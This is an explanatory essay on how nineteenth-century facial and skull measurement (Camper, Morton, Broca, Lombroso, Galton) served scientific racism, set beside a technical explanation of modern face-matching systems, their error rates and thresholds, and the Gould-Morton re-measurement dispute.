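# Facial measurement in scientific racism and what it implies for auditing facial recognition and face-based inference

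## What are physiognomy, facial recognition and face-based inference?

Physiognomy is the practice of judging a person's character or abilities from the face or body. It goes back to ancient Greece, and nineteenth-century scientists drew on it when they measured faces and skulls to rank human races. Facial recognition is a computer technology that compares images of faces to work out whether they show the same person. It has been in development since the 1960s. Face-based inference is a looser term for software that estimates something about a person, such as age, mood or personality, from a single image of their face.

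Critics often say that these systems bring back race science in digital form. Which of these systems is that true of, if any? What should an auditor, who tests a system, its data and its use against stated standards, do differently because of that history?

### Reading heads and measuring them

According to the US National Library of Medicine, physiognomy developed from a kind of fortune telling into a method that Greek philosophers and physicians based on a supposed symmetry between soul and body. *Physiognomica*, a treatise that scholars attribute to followers of Aristotle, claims that a person's traits can be inferred from their resemblance to an animal, their ethnicity and their facial expression. The Swiss theologian Johann Caspar Lavater made the practice popular again from the 1770s, and it kept some scientific standing into the twentieth century.

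Phrenologists judged character from the skull rather than the face. The German physician Franz Joseph Gall argued in 1796 that each mental faculty has its own place in the brain, and his collaborator Johann Gaspar Spurzheim gave the doctrine its name. According to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Phrenology*, practitioners thought the brain had a small organ for each faculty, and judged the size of each organ by feeling the head for bumps and hollows. The Scottish phrenologist George Combe, for example, held that a prominent organ of "Ideality", together with strong faculties for approbation, form and colour, made its owner fashionable and fond of architecture.

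Craniometry is the measurement of skulls, which does not in itself involve inferring anything about a person's mind. Anthropologists still use it to trace the origin of ancient remains. Nineteenth-century craniometrists usually wanted to infer mental traits as well. *The fault in his seeds* (Mitchell, 2018) describes how the Philadelphia physician Samuel George Morton measured the volume of the braincase as a stand-in for brain size and used the results to rank the intelligence of races.

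Scientific racism is the use of scientific methods or authority to claim that some races are naturally inferior to others. The encyclopedia entry *Scientific Racism, History of* traces it to the combination of two beliefs: that humanity divides into natural groups of unequal worth, and that science is a source of authoritative knowledge. It overlaps with eugenics, but eugenics was a programme for "improving" populations through selective breeding (US National Human Genome Research Institute, *Eugenics and Scientific Racism*). Physiognomy, phrenology and craniometry are techniques, and scientific racism is a conclusion that people used all three to support. A phrenologist could examine the bumps on individual clients' heads without ever comparing races, and measuring skull volumes, as craniometrists did, did not require any claim about character.

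Police could also use the same measurements to identify people, without inferring anything about their character. Alphonse Bertillon, a French police clerk, devised a filing system for the bodily measurements that police took after an arrest. A surviving Bertillon card from 1922 records that a man who robbed the US mail had a head 20.4 centimetres long and 16 wide, and a right ear of 6.9. The man had several names, and those measurements helped police to recognise him when he used a different one. The Italian physician Cesare Lombroso also measured thousands of offenders, but he was hoping to find out what a born criminal looks like rather than to identify individuals.

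### Matching, classification and trait inference

Software now does both jobs, and a third that sits somewhere between them.

*Face matching* means deciding whether two images show the same person. A phone does this when it compares a new image with its owner's stored record before unlocking, and police do it when they search a mugshot database for the person in an image.

*Face classification* means assigning a face to a category, such as a gender, age band or race. A website does this when it estimates from a selfie whether a visitor is old enough to buy alcohol.

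*Trait inference* means estimating an inner quality, such as honesty, criminality, personality or sexual orientation, from a person's face. For example, hiring software might score an applicant's personality from their face in a video interview.

People use "facial recognition" for several different tasks. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) calls that usage confusing and separates the tasks by the number of images they use: recognition compares two, while classification analyses one. It counts guesses at age, sex, mood and criminality as classification, though it dismisses the inference of criminality and sexuality as debunked pseudoscience. Trait inference is worth separating from classification too, because a date of birth can show whether an age estimate was right, but no comparable record exists for honesty.

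The National Academies suggest that people still use the term "facial recognition" loosely because developers build face matchers and gender classifiers in the same way, by training neural networks on large sets of labelled photographs. The best-known example of this loose usage involves "Gender Shades", a 2018 study of bias in commercial software that guesses whether a face is male or female. The study drew wide attention to demographic differences in face recognition, although none of the systems it tested could identify people.

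There is some reason to confuse matching with classification. A matching system has to reduce a face to a compact record, and the National Academies warn that such records can reveal other information about a person, including sex. A company that holds data for matching may therefore also hold data it could use for classification, even if it never does.

### How a matching system works

Suppose a detective wants to identify a person in a still from a shop's camera. The first part of the software, the detector, finds the face, straightens it, crops it and shrinks it to a small square, sometimes only 112 pixels on a side. Pores and single hairs can't be seen at that size. Human examiners prefer large images because a small detail, such as a mole that shows in one photo and not in the other, can clear a suspect.

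Next, a feature extractor turns the square into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that engineers also call a "template" or "feature vector". The extractor is a neural network, which does many simple calculations in layers. The first layer weights, averages and combines the pixels in many ways, each later layer does something similar to the output of the layer before, and the last layer outputs the embedding. None of the numbers has to correspond to a feature a person would name, such as the width of a nose. Embeddings are useful if they are similar for photos of the same person, despite changes in lighting, expression or age, and dissimilar for photos of different people.

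A comparator then scores the similarity. It treats two embeddings, *a* and *b*, as arrows in a space with very many dimensions and measures how close together they lie. One common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The score is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows. In a database search, the software typically scores the detective's image against every stored embedding and sorts the results.

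Developers choose their own scoring scales, so a score of 0.9 should not be read as a 90% chance of a match. The National Academies give examples of scales that run from 0 to 1, 0 to 100, 0 to 19,000 and 2 to 3. A low score is also ambiguous, since a blurred photo of the right person can score as low as a sharp photo of a stranger.

A facial recognition system reports a possible match when a score reaches the *match threshold*. The system's owner sets this threshold, often on the supplier's advice. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, some British police forces use 0.6 for live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by and compare their faces with a watchlist.

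The last step is to return candidates. An airport boarding gate has to act more or less on its own, so it should return only someone who clears a high threshold. Criminal investigators commonly use no threshold. Their software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces in the database, however weak the likeness, and a human reviewer makes the choice. It therefore returns candidates even when the person in the still is not in the database.

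### Where the embedding comes from

In the earliest facial recognition systems, people decided which features of a face mattered. In California in the mid-1960s, Woodrow Bledsoe and colleagues had operators mark landmarks on each photograph, and a computer then compared 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth. This somewhat resembles Bertillon's method, with a computer making the comparisons.

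Modern developers pick no distances. They gather photographs, each with a label for whose face it is, and adjust the network until its embeddings sort the people correctly. Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, describe one influential recipe, the triplet loss, which arrived with a system by the name of FaceNet. Training takes three photos at a time: an "anchor", a second photo of the same person (the "positive"), and a photo of somebody else (the "negative"). With *d* for the distance between two embeddings, the penalty is

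loss = max(0, *d*(anchor, positive) − *d*(anchor, negative) + margin)

Suppose two photos of the same person lie 0.8 apart, a stranger's photo lies 0.9 from the anchor, and the developer wants a margin of 0.2. The stranger's photo is only 0.1 further away than the matching one, so the loss is 0.8 − 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.1. The training program then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the loss, which pulls the matching pair together or pushes the stranger's photo away. Once the gap reaches the margin, the loss is zero and those three photos no longer affect the weights. Newer training methods use different geometry for the same purpose.

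Once this has been repeated over enough photographs, the network can distinguish people who were not in its training data. Facebook researchers showed in 2014 that the general approach works well, using 800 to 1,200 photos of each of 4,030 people. Developers now train on photos of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people.

Nobody specifies which facial distances count, and it is hard to identify afterwards which ones did. Kim and colleagues describe the resulting features as "highly discriminative but opaque". Scars, expression and age all go into the same list of numbers, and it is hard to tell which of them led to a particular match. People still decide whose photographs to collect, how to label them and what the training should penalise.

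### Four error rates and one threshold

Face-matching software can wrongly match images of two different people or fail to match two images of the same person. Testers count these errors separately, and count them differently for database searches and one-to-one comparisons. The definitions below follow *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), a guide from NIST, the US standards institute that runs large public tests of this software.

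| Measure | Number on top | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| True positive identification rate (database search) | Searches that return the right person at or above the threshold | All searches for people who are in the database |
| False positive identification rate (database search) | Searches that return anyone at or above the threshold | All searches for people who are not in the database |
| False match rate (one-to-one) | Pairs that score at or above the threshold | All pairs that show two different people |
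| False non-match rate (one-to-one) | Pairs that score below the threshold | All pairs that show the same person |

NIST wants the false match rate measured on pairs of different people who are similar in age, sex and ethnicity, because telling a young woman from an old man would be too easy a test.

Suppose a gym admits members by face, and ten members and ten strangers come to the door one evening. Compared with their own stored photos, the members score 0.95, 0.93, 0.91, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.79, 0.74, 0.68 and 0.57. The strangers have no stored photos, but each resembles some member a little, and their highest scores against the members' photos are 0.81, 0.72, 0.66, 0.61, 0.55, 0.52, 0.47, 0.44, 0.38 and 0.31.

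| Threshold | Members who get in (true positive rate) | Strangers who get in (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9 of 10 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| 0.70 | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 0.85 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |

No threshold at the gym admits every member and stops every stranger. Moving it reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Which kind is worse depends on the consequences. A member who is wrongly turned away loses a few seconds trying the door again, while a false match in a police search can lead to an arrest. Real systems are far more accurate than the gym's, but they face the same trade-off. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a British test of software that police use, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches with no threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches,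 but its true positive rate fell to 91.9%.

The rates also don't account for how many of the people scanned are on the watchlist. If the gym's camera were moved to a busy street, with the threshold still at 0.70, and ten people on a watchlist and 1,000 others passed by, the system would correctly flag eight people and wrongly flag about 200. Its false positive identification rate would still be 20%, but roughly 96% of its alerts would be wrong.

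The chance of a false match also grows with the size of the database. If each comparison with a stranger has a small chance *f* of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, then a search of *N* people returns at least one false match with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *f* while that product stays small. A false match rate of one in a million, which is excellent for a phone, leads to a false match in nearly one in ten searches of a database of 100,000 people. Independence is a simplification, since twins and siblings break it and some search software doesn't work through the database one comparison at a time. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) applies the same scaling to a live system, giving about one false alert per 5,700 passers-by with 18,000 images on the watchlist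 and one per 57,000 with 1,800.

A system normally applies one threshold to everybody because, as NIST points out, it usually cannot adjust the threshold according to who is in the photo. If photos of different people from one group tend to get higher similarity scores than photos of different people from another group, the first group will have more false matches at the same threshold.

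## How did nineteenth-century scientists turn faces and skulls into racial rankings?

Calipers can measure a skull's length and lead shot its volume, but a person has to decide that a longer or roomier skull is better. Similarly, a face-matching program scores a pair of photographs, but a person decides how high a score counts as a match. For most of the well-known skull-measuring techniques, it is possible to identify the step where someone decided which skulls were better.

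### Lavater's profiles and Camper's angle

Lavater measured very little and gave his readers no numbers they could check. He had sitters' shadows traced onto paper and read their character from the outline. A 1797 edition of his essays, displayed by the National Library of Medicine, includes the profiles of twelve men of various nationalities, so he was already comparing peoples as well as individuals.

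In 1770, the Dutch anatomist Petrus Camper presented a method for measuring the profile of a skull. According to the encyclopedia entry *Facial Angle*, it was published in 1791, two years after his death. Camper drew a skull from the side and added two lines. *Petrus Camper (1722-1789)*, a website about his work, describes one line as running from the base of the nose to the earhole, and the other from the front of the incisors to the most prominent part of the forehead. The facial angle is the angle where these lines cross. A jutting jaw or a sloping forehead makes it smaller, and an upright profile brings it close to 90°.

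| Head | Camper's facial angle |
|---|---|
| Tailed monkey | 42° |
| Young orangutan | 58° |
| Angolan and Kalmyk (a people of the Russian steppe) | 70° |
| European | 80° |
| Roman statues | 95° |
| Greek statues | 100° |

Camper based these values on very few skulls. The historian Sommer (2024), in *Esthetics, Diagrammatics, and Metrics*, counts only eight from Africa and Asia in Camper's collection. One Kalmyk skull represented all of Asia, and the skull of an Angolan child whom he had dissected in public in Amsterdam represented Black Africans. He took the top of the scale from classical sculpture rather than living people, redrawing a European head with a steeper and steeper facial line until it matched the sculptures' proportions. He regarded anything above 80° as art. At the bottom of the scale, he left another monkey, at 50°, out of the published series. It appears in a 1768 sketch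 described in the Leiden Special Collections Blog's *Petrus Campers facial angle theory and the missing monkey*.

Camper ranked heads by beauty, placing them in a row with a monkey at one end and a Greek god at the other. According to a surgical journal's editorial, *Head Shape Configuration Over the Centuries* (2017), he judged Africans the furthest from the classical ideal but passed no judgement on anyone's intelligence. According to Sommer, he believed that all humans descended from Adam and Eve, and he wrote that the resemblance between the Angolan skull and an ape's disappeared once one looked at the rest of the head and body. His choice of ideal still did some damage. *Thinking About Craniometry* (2020) points out that Camper assumed no marked differences in intellect between peoples, yet took for granted that Greek statues showed what a head ought to look like.

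Other naturalists soon turned the scale of beauty into a scale of intelligence. The French anatomist Georges Cuvier compared the size of the face with the size of the skull, and took the result to show how far the senses outweighed the mind in each race. He ranked Europeans first, then Asians, then Black Africans. Julien-Joseph Virey, also French, described a ladder rising from the orangutan through the "Hottentot" (a colonial name for the Khoekhoe of southern Africa) and other Africans to the white man.

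Several of their colleagues objected. Johann Friedrich Blumenbach, the German physician whose five human "varieties" Morton later borrowed, pointed out that very different skulls could have the same facial angle. The English physician James Cowles Prichard complained in 1813 that Camper was judging whole peoples from single skulls by a single measurement. Even Morton, in *Crania Americana* (1839), called the facial angle "no criterion of mental intelligence". He explained that a bony ridge between the eyes could give a skull an angle of 80° even if the forehead behind it sloped back steeply. He kept measuring the angle but based his ranking on something else.

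### Morton's seed and shot

Morton collected skulls to estimate brain size. *Samuel George Morton and His (Paper) Skulls* (Sommer, 2024) describes how army doctors, missionaries, settlers and officials sent them to him in Philadelphia, often after robbing graves, while the United States was driving eastern Native nations off their land. He owned 867 skulls by the time he died in 1851.

His procedure had four steps.

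1. Choose adult skulls and leave out those of people he classed as "idiots".
2. Fill the braincase with white pepper seed.
3. Pour the seed into a graduated cylinder and read off the volume in cubic inches.
4. Sort the skulls into Blumenbach's five groups and take the mean of each.

Morton first measured the capacity of skulls by filling them with seed, which he chose because the grains were round, hard and even in size. Water would have been more exact, as the anatomist Wyman wrote in 1868, but skulls leak. Morton then found that his results varied, partly because of an assistant's mistakes, so he measured the skulls again himself with lead shot an eighth of an inch across. In *Observations on the Size of the Brain in Various Races and Families* (1849), he reported that repeated measurements of one skull now agreed to within a cubic inch. Later researchers re-measured the collection and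 largely confirmed his shot figures.

| Group, in Morton's terms | Skulls in 1839 | Mean in 1839 (seed) | Mean in 1849 (shot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian | 52 | 87 | none given; families range from 80 to 92 |
| Mongolian | 10 | 83 | 82 |
| Malay | 18 | 81 | 85 |
| American | 147 | 80 | 79 |
| Ethiopian or "Negro" | 29 | 78 | 83 for Africans and African Americans; 75 for "Hottentots" and for Australians |

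The printers of *Crania Americana* gave the American mean as 82, and Mitchell reproduces a copy in which Morton corrected it to 80 by hand.

The 1839 column looks like a ranking, with Caucasians at the top and Africans at the bottom. Morton had put a very similar ranking at the front of the book, before any of the measurements. There he described Caucasians as the race that most easily "attains the highest intellectual endowments", and gave each of the others a short character sketch, drawn largely from travellers and earlier writers. He never tested anybody's intelligence, so the skull volumes could match his opinion of each race but could not show that it was right.

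Some of Morton's measurements did not fit his racial ranking. He divided Native Americans into a "Toltecan" family, which included the builders of the Peruvian and Mexican civilisations, and a "barbarous" one. The barbarous skulls were larger, averaging 82.4 cubic inches against 76.8 for the Toltecan ones. He called this "curious" and turned to the front part of the braincase, which took up 42.3% of the Toltecan skulls and 41.8% of the others. Three of the Inuit skulls he had borrowed averaged 87 cubic inches, the same as his Caucasian skulls.

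By 1849, Morton's skull measurements no longer fit a neat racial ranking. Native Africans averaged 83 cubic inches, more than his Chinese, Bengali, Mexican, Peruvian or ancient Egyptian skulls, although he thought of Egypt as the cradle of the arts and sciences. He declined to give an overall mean for Caucasians because small-headed Hindus and Egyptians made up so much of the sample. He wrote that a fair comparison would need a matching proportion of small-headed "Hottentots" and Australians in the Black group. He didn't have the skulls to do this, so he guessed that the means would be about 87 for Caucasians and at most 78 for the Black group. He wrote that this would confirm a gap of at least nine cubic inches, which was the final version of the best-known number in American craniometry.

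### Tiedemann's millet

In 1836, three years before *Crania Americana*, the German anatomist Tiedemann published similar measurements and drew the opposite conclusion. In *On the Brain of the Negro, Compared with That of the European*, he told the Royal Society in London that there was no innate difference in intellect between Africans and Europeans.

He weighed each skull empty, filled it with dry millet through the hole at its base, weighed it again and subtracted. The skulls of the African men held between 32 and 54 ounces of millet, and those of the European men between 33 and 57. He also compared the structure of the brains and found no important difference. He argued that anatomists who thought otherwise had applied Camper's angle to a few skulls from coastal peoples whom the slave trade had ruined.

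Tiedemann listed every skull and was impressed by how much the groups overlapped, but he didn't calculate averages. The averages from his tables are about 41 ounces for the European men and 38 for the African men, proportionally about the same gap as Morton's in 1839. Mitchell calls the two men's results nearly equivalent and attributes their different conclusions to interpretation. Tiedemann argued for equality and abolition, and Morton argued for hierarchy.

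That comparison helps Tiedemann less than it may seem to, because he shared Morton's premise that a larger brain meant a stronger mind. Anyone who accepts that premise has to account for those three ounces. His examples of Black scholars and writers, such as Anton Wilhelm Amo, who took a doctorate at Wittenberg, and the poet Phillis Wheatley, were better evidence than his skull measurements. He also argued that travellers who reported on the character of enslaved people were describing the effects of slavery.

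### *Types of Mankind* and the defence of slavery

Besides studying brain size, Morton's followers wanted to show that the races had separate origins, a doctrine known as polygenism. Morton had written in 1839 that three thousand years had not changed the skin and hair of Black Africans, and that each race had probably been fitted to its own region from the beginning. Ancient Egypt mattered to this argument because its monuments already showed people of different appearance, and the short biblical chronology that many readers accepted left too little time for one family to have become so varied. In *Crania Ægyptiaca* (1844), Morton went further, concluding that Black people in ancient Egypt had mostly been servants and slaves, as they were in America.

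George Gliddon, a former US consul in Cairo, had supplied more than a hundred of the Egyptian skulls and billed Morton for the grave-robbing and the bribes. In 1854 he and Josiah Nott published *Types of Mankind* in Morton's honour. Nott was a surgeon and plantation owner, according to Sommer's *Prichard's Third Edition of Researches (1846-47)* (2024). The book included an essay by the Harvard zoologist Louis Agassiz, with a world map that gave each race its own zone. One engraving showed the head and skull of a Greek statue, the Apollo Belvedere, above those of a Black man and a chimpanzee. Camper had arranged heads in a similar sequence, but Nott and Gliddon used theirs to argue that the people in it were not related.

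Politicians found the work useful. In 1844 Gliddon introduced Morton's research to John C. Calhoun, the US Secretary of State, who was defending slavery to the British government during the dispute over annexing Texas. When Morton died, the *Charleston Medical Journal* said the South should regard him as a benefactor for "giving to the negro his true position as an inferior race". Morton's research gave slaveholders an answer to critics abroad that didn't sound like self-interest, although they had not needed craniometry to own slaves and many preferred biblical arguments to Nott's.

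Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and become the best-known Black abolitionist in the United States, replied in 1854, the year *Types of Mankind* came out. In *The Claims of the Negro Ethnologically Considered*, an address to students in Ohio, he named Morton, Nott, Gliddon and Agassiz and made four arguments against them.

Frederick Douglass said ethnologists rigged their illustrations by giving the European a noble head and the African a distorted one. He listed Black ministers, lecturers and writers whose heads looked nothing like the engravings. He also questioned the ethnologists' motives, since nearly all Americans who believed the races had separate origins also believed in the right to enslave. He thought hardship could shape a body, and compared the stooped and neglected poor he had seen in Ireland with enslaved plantation workers. He said educated Irish people looked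 quite different.

Douglass's last argument was that even if ethnologists could prove that Black people had a separate origin, Black people would still be human beings with human rights. Unlike Tiedemann's, this argument makes skull volumes irrelevant to the question of slavery.

### Retzius, Broca and the index

In the 1840s the Swedish anatomist Anders Retzius began to sort peoples by the shape of the head rather than its size. The measure that grew out of his work is the cephalic index:

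cephalic index = 100 × (greatest breadth of the head) / (greatest length of the head)

*Crania Americana* gives the skull dimensions of two Araucanian chiefs whom the Chilean army killed in the same battle in 1835. Both skulls were 5.4 inches broad, but one was 6.9 inches long and the other 6.7. Their indices, calculated as 100 times breadth divided by length, are about 78 and 81. Anthropologists later agreed to call skulls with an index below 75 long-headed, or dolichocephalic, and those above 80 short-headed, or brachycephalic. Under that rule, a difference of 0.2 inches in length puts the second skull in the short-headed class and the first between the two classes.

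The cephalic index is only a ratio, and neither end of it is obviously better. But Retzius thought that short-headed people had lived in Europe in the Stone Age and that more advanced, long-headed invaders had displaced them. Long heads thus came to stand for progress, which favored Swedes over the French.

The French surgeon Paul Broca disputed that story, and he responded to such disputes by measuring more carefully. He founded the Anthropological Society of Paris in 1859, designed instruments, weighed brains at autopsy and published detailed instructions for taking dozens of measurements, including how to pour and pack the shot. *Codifying a Diagrammatics of 'Race'* (Sommer, 2024) treats his system as the high point of the international work that Morton had started. Two anthropologists who followed Broca's instructions could expect to get similar numbers from the same skull.

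Scientists had to interpret skull measurements themselves, because the instructions for taking them did not explain what the numbers meant. Broca believed that brains were larger in men than in women, in eminent men than in mediocre ones, and in "superior" races than in "inferior" ones. By 1873 he had to admit that Inuit, Sámi, Malays and Tatars would rank above the most civilised Europeans by skull capacity. He concluded that a large brain did not prove a race superior but continued to treat a small one as a sign of inferiority, so no measurement could have displaced Europeans from the top of his ranking.

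Anténor Firmin, a Haitian lawyer, joined Broca's society in 1884 and sat among members who regarded him as their natural inferior. He considered asking for a debate on this, decided that they would treat him as an intruder, and wrote a book instead. *The Equality of the Human Races* (1885) replied to Arthur de Gobineau's essay on their inequality, and much of it consists of the anthropologists' own tables. Firmin showed that their figures for skull capacity, head shape and brain weight put peoples in different orders, often with Africans and Europeans side by side. He argued that anthropologists were therefore choosing a ranking rather than discovering one. He also cited the achievements of ancient Egypt, which he regarded as a Black civilisation, and of the Haitians who had freed themselves and founded a state.

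Firmin was a better reader of the tables than most of the men who had made them, but the society largely ignored him.

### Colonial rule and immigration quotas

Officials in British India applied Broca's kind of measurement to living faces. Herbert Risley, a civil servant, had assistants measure members of Bengal's castes and calculated a nasal index for each group (the width of the nose divided by its height, times 100). In 1891 he announced as a law of caste in eastern India that the wider a man's nose, the lower his status. He took this as evidence that caste had begun as a racial hierarchy, with fair-skinned invaders at the top. The colonial government put him in charge of the 1901 census, in which officials ranked castes by social precedence, based on local opinion rather than measurement. Risley's theory still allowed British administrators to treat the social order they were recording,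 and helping to entrench, as a fact of nature.

Mitchell includes "manifest destiny", the belief that white Americans were meant to take the continent, among the causes that Morton's rankings supported. In an essay in *Crania Americana*, the phrenologist George Combe judged that Native Americans had remained barbaric and had no inclination to learn from the Europeans around them. A reader could easily conclude that taking Native American land did no great harm to civilisation.

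The cephalic index had its largest political effect in the United States, where it affected European immigrants. In 1899 the economist William Ripley used head shape, height and colouring to divide Europeans into Teutonic, Alpine and Mediterranean races. Madison Grant, a New York lawyer, ranked the three in *The Passing of the Great Race* (1916), placing the tall, long-headed northerners first and calling them Nordic. Grant then chaired a eugenics committee that advised Congress to base immigration quotas on the census of 1890, which predated most immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Congress did so in 1924, setting each nationality's quota at 2% of the number of its people living in the country in 1890. Many members had other reasons for voting for the law, such as wages and fear of radicals, so skull measurements were not its only cause.

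### Criminal types

From the 1870s, scientists also looked for types they considered inferior within their own populations. Lombroso, an Italian physician, argued that born criminals were throwbacks to an earlier stage of evolution. The signs he looked for included a sloping brow, a large jaw and a thin upper lip. He thought "savages" and apes shared many of these signs. He took the racial ranking as proven and used it to grade Italians.

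Lombroso turned measurements into criminal types by counting signs of degeneration. In their book on female offenders (1893), he and Guglielmo Ferrero defined a complete criminal type as a person with four or more signs and a half-type as a person with three. People with fewer did not count as a type. The list of possible signs was long and Lombroso decided what belonged on it, so the scheme was less exact than it seems. The English prison doctor Charles Goring later tested the theory by comparing measurements of convicts with those of other people. According to History News Network's *The Racist History Behind Facial Recognition*, Lombroso also proposed using face and body measurements to separate schoolchildren he considered inferior from their "better-endowed companions".

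The English polymath Francis Galton tried to find the criminal face without deciding in advance which features marked it. He obtained photographs of convicts from the head of the English prison service, sorted them by type of crime, and used a camera to average them. His 1878 paper, partly reproduced by the National Library of Medicine, describes the method. Galton hung a pack of portraits on pins so that each face sat in the same position in front of the camera. He exposed the same plate to each portrait for ten seconds, capping the lens while he removed the front portrait to reveal the next. Eight portraits took a total exposure of eighty seconds.

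At each point on the plate the result is roughly the mean of the originals:

composite = (portrait 1 + portrait 2 + … + portrait *n*) / *n*

In a composite of eight portraits, a scar on one man's cheek gets an eighth of the exposure and nearly vanishes, while features that all eight faces have in the same place come out clearly. If murderers shared a facial type, it should have appeared in a composite of their portraits.

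Galton's composite portraits of criminals did not reveal a criminal type. Heynen's *Biometric Aesthetics* quotes his report that the composites were "much better looking" than the men who went into them, and that the "special villainous irregularities" had disappeared. Galton wrote that what remained was the common humanity underneath. His result, which he reported honestly, counts against Lombroso as well, since features that most criminals shared should have survived the averaging. But Galton was reluctant to give up the idea of a type, and suggested that the composites showed the kind of man who was liable to fall into crime.

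Heynen points out that Galton's method was circular, and would have been even if the composite had looked villainous. Galton chose the portraits by category and then treated the blend as a picture of that category. Portraits of any eight men will blend into a face, and the viewer learns from the label what the face is meant to represent. Galton later used composites to look for the ideal type of each race, and the Nazi eugenicist Hans F. K. Günther cited his research in a book that German schools made compulsory reading.

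## Why did the measurements not support the rankings?

A ranking like Morton's can go wrong in four ways. The measurements may be inaccurate. The skulls may not represent the people they are supposed to stand for. Skull volume may have little to do with intelligence. Even a real difference between groups may come from diet, poverty or climate rather than heredity. People easily confuse these faults, and then a defence of Morton's accuracy sounds like a defence of his conclusions. That happened in 2011, when a team of anthropologists re-measured his skulls.

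### Did Morton fudge his numbers?

The Harvard palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Morton of unconscious bias in a 1978 article in *Science* and again in his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*. He thought Morton was honest and praised him for publishing his data. Gould's evidence was Morton's switch from filling skulls with seed to filling them with lead shot. Seed is light and easy to compress, so a measurer can fit more into a skull by pressing. Gould trusted the shot figures and used them to check the seed figures. He estimated that the switch raised the African average by 5.4 cubic inches, the Native American average by 2.2 and the Caucasian average by 1.8. If seed had simply been a poor material, he argued, all the averages should have risen by about the same amount. He imagined Morton filling a large African skull lightly, then pushing seed into a small Caucasian one with his thumb.

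Gould called this a plausible scenario, and he never handled the skulls. He also accused Morton of including or leaving out subgroups to get the averages he expected. When Gould recalculated the averages, he found no real differences between the races.

Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues (2011), in *The Mismeasure of Science*, re-measured 308 of the 670 skulls whose volumes Morton had published. After allowing for the difference between their method and his, they counted a skull as mismeasured if his figure was more than 5.5% off, and found only seven. Morton had overstated the volume of three, including two he classed as "Negro", which is the opposite of what Gould's theory predicts. The four he understated were all Native American, but Native American skulls made up much of the collection, and the team found no more such errors than chance would produce.

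They also found mistakes in Gould's work. Gould had written that Morton never calculated averages for Native American subgroups, but Morton reported them at least twelve times in *Crania Americana*. Gould's own, higher average for Native Americans depended on leaving out 34 of 144 skulls because they came from very small subgroups, and his rule did not justify excluding six of those subgroups. Discover's *The Mismeasure of Stephen Jay Gould* recounts that Gould had already admitted to misreading an 89 as an 80 and failing to notice because the lower number suited his expectations.

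Newspapers reported that the re-measurement had debunked Gould. The philosopher Michael Weisberg disagreed in *Remeasuring man* (2014). He conceded that Gould had made errors and overstated his case, but thought that most of his arguments were sound. The main objection, stated in *Morton, Gould, and Bias* (Weisberg and Paul, 2016), was that Lewis and colleagues (2011) had checked Morton's shot measurements, which Gould had always accepted. Gould's charge concerned the seed measurements, and re-measuring the skulls could not settle it. When the journal invited Lewis and colleagues to respond, they referred readers to their original paper.

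Morton had published both seed and shot measurements for each Native American skull, and the changes from seed to shot ranged from a fall of 10 cubic inches to a rise of 12. Lewis and colleagues thought this looked like plain error, some of it by Morton's assistant. Kaplan, Pigliucci and Banta (2015) tested that explanation in *Gould on Morton, Redux*. Gould's African figure rested on 18 skulls that Morton had apparently measured again with shot, so the three repeatedly drew 18 Native American skulls at random and calculated the average change. It exceeded 5 cubic inches far less than 1% of the time. Random error alone was therefore very unlikely to produce an average rise like the 5.4 cubic inches Gould calculated for African skulls.

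In 2018, Mitchell found a better explanation in Morton's own copy of his 1840 catalogue. Morton had written seed measurements in it by hand, which allowed a skull-by-skull comparison for 42 skulls outside the Native American group.

| Group, in Morton's terms | Rise from seed to shot, Gould's estimate (cubic inches) | Rise in the same skulls, Mitchell | Skulls compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian | 5.4 | 1.9 | 5 |
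| American | 2.2 | 2.2 | 111 |
| Caucasian | 1.8 | 3.4 | 22 |
| Malay | none given | 4.3 | 13 |
| Mongolian | none given | 2.0 | 2 |

In these skulls, the African average rose less than the Caucasian one. Gould's figure of 5.4 probably came from comparing different sets of skulls. He compared the seed average of 29 African skulls with the shot average of 18, because Morton had borrowed many of his 1839 skulls from friends and never remeasured them. Kaplan and colleagues' test does not support Gould's figure, since it shows only that random error in the same skulls would not produce it.

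Five African skulls are a small sample, and most of the seed measurements for the African, Caucasian and Mongolian groups are still missing. Mitchell accepts that Gould's charge could still be true, but nothing in the surviving data supports it, and the seed errors, though large, were probably random.

Measurement error remained a general problem in craniometry. The London statistician Alice Lee reported that two experimenters' averages for the same series of skulls could differ by 15 to 40 cubic centimetres. In *Data for the Problem of Evolution in Man* (Lee, 1901), she advised against drawing racial conclusions from gaps smaller than 40 cubic centimetres (about 2.4 cubic inches) if different people had done the measuring. Morton and his assistant shared the measuring in 1839, and three of the four gaps between neighbouring groups in his table that year were smaller than that.

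### Whose skulls were they?

Kaplan and colleagues think that Gould and his critics were both arguing about the wrong thing. An average describes a people only if the skulls measured are representative of that people, and Morton relied on whatever skulls his correspondents could get and the labels they gave them. He asked for skulls from peoples he had too few of, but that did not make the collection representative of any of them.

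It isn't clear what a representative collection would have looked like. By 1839, disease and killing had wiped out some Native American peoples and greatly reduced others, so a researcher would have had to decide whether to represent the survivors or the population before Europeans arrived. The researcher would also have had to decide whether to include people of mixed ancestry. Morton's groups were also a problem, since he put Aboriginal Australians and Africans in one race.

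The mix of skulls in a collection can change the average without anyone making a mistake. Morton's "Toltecan" skulls averaged 76.8 cubic inches and his "barbarous" ones 82.4. A collection of the two would average 81.0 if one-quarter of the skulls were Toltecan and 78.2 if three-quarters were. That difference of 2.8 cubic inches is larger than the two-cubic-inch gap between his Native American and African averages in 1839.

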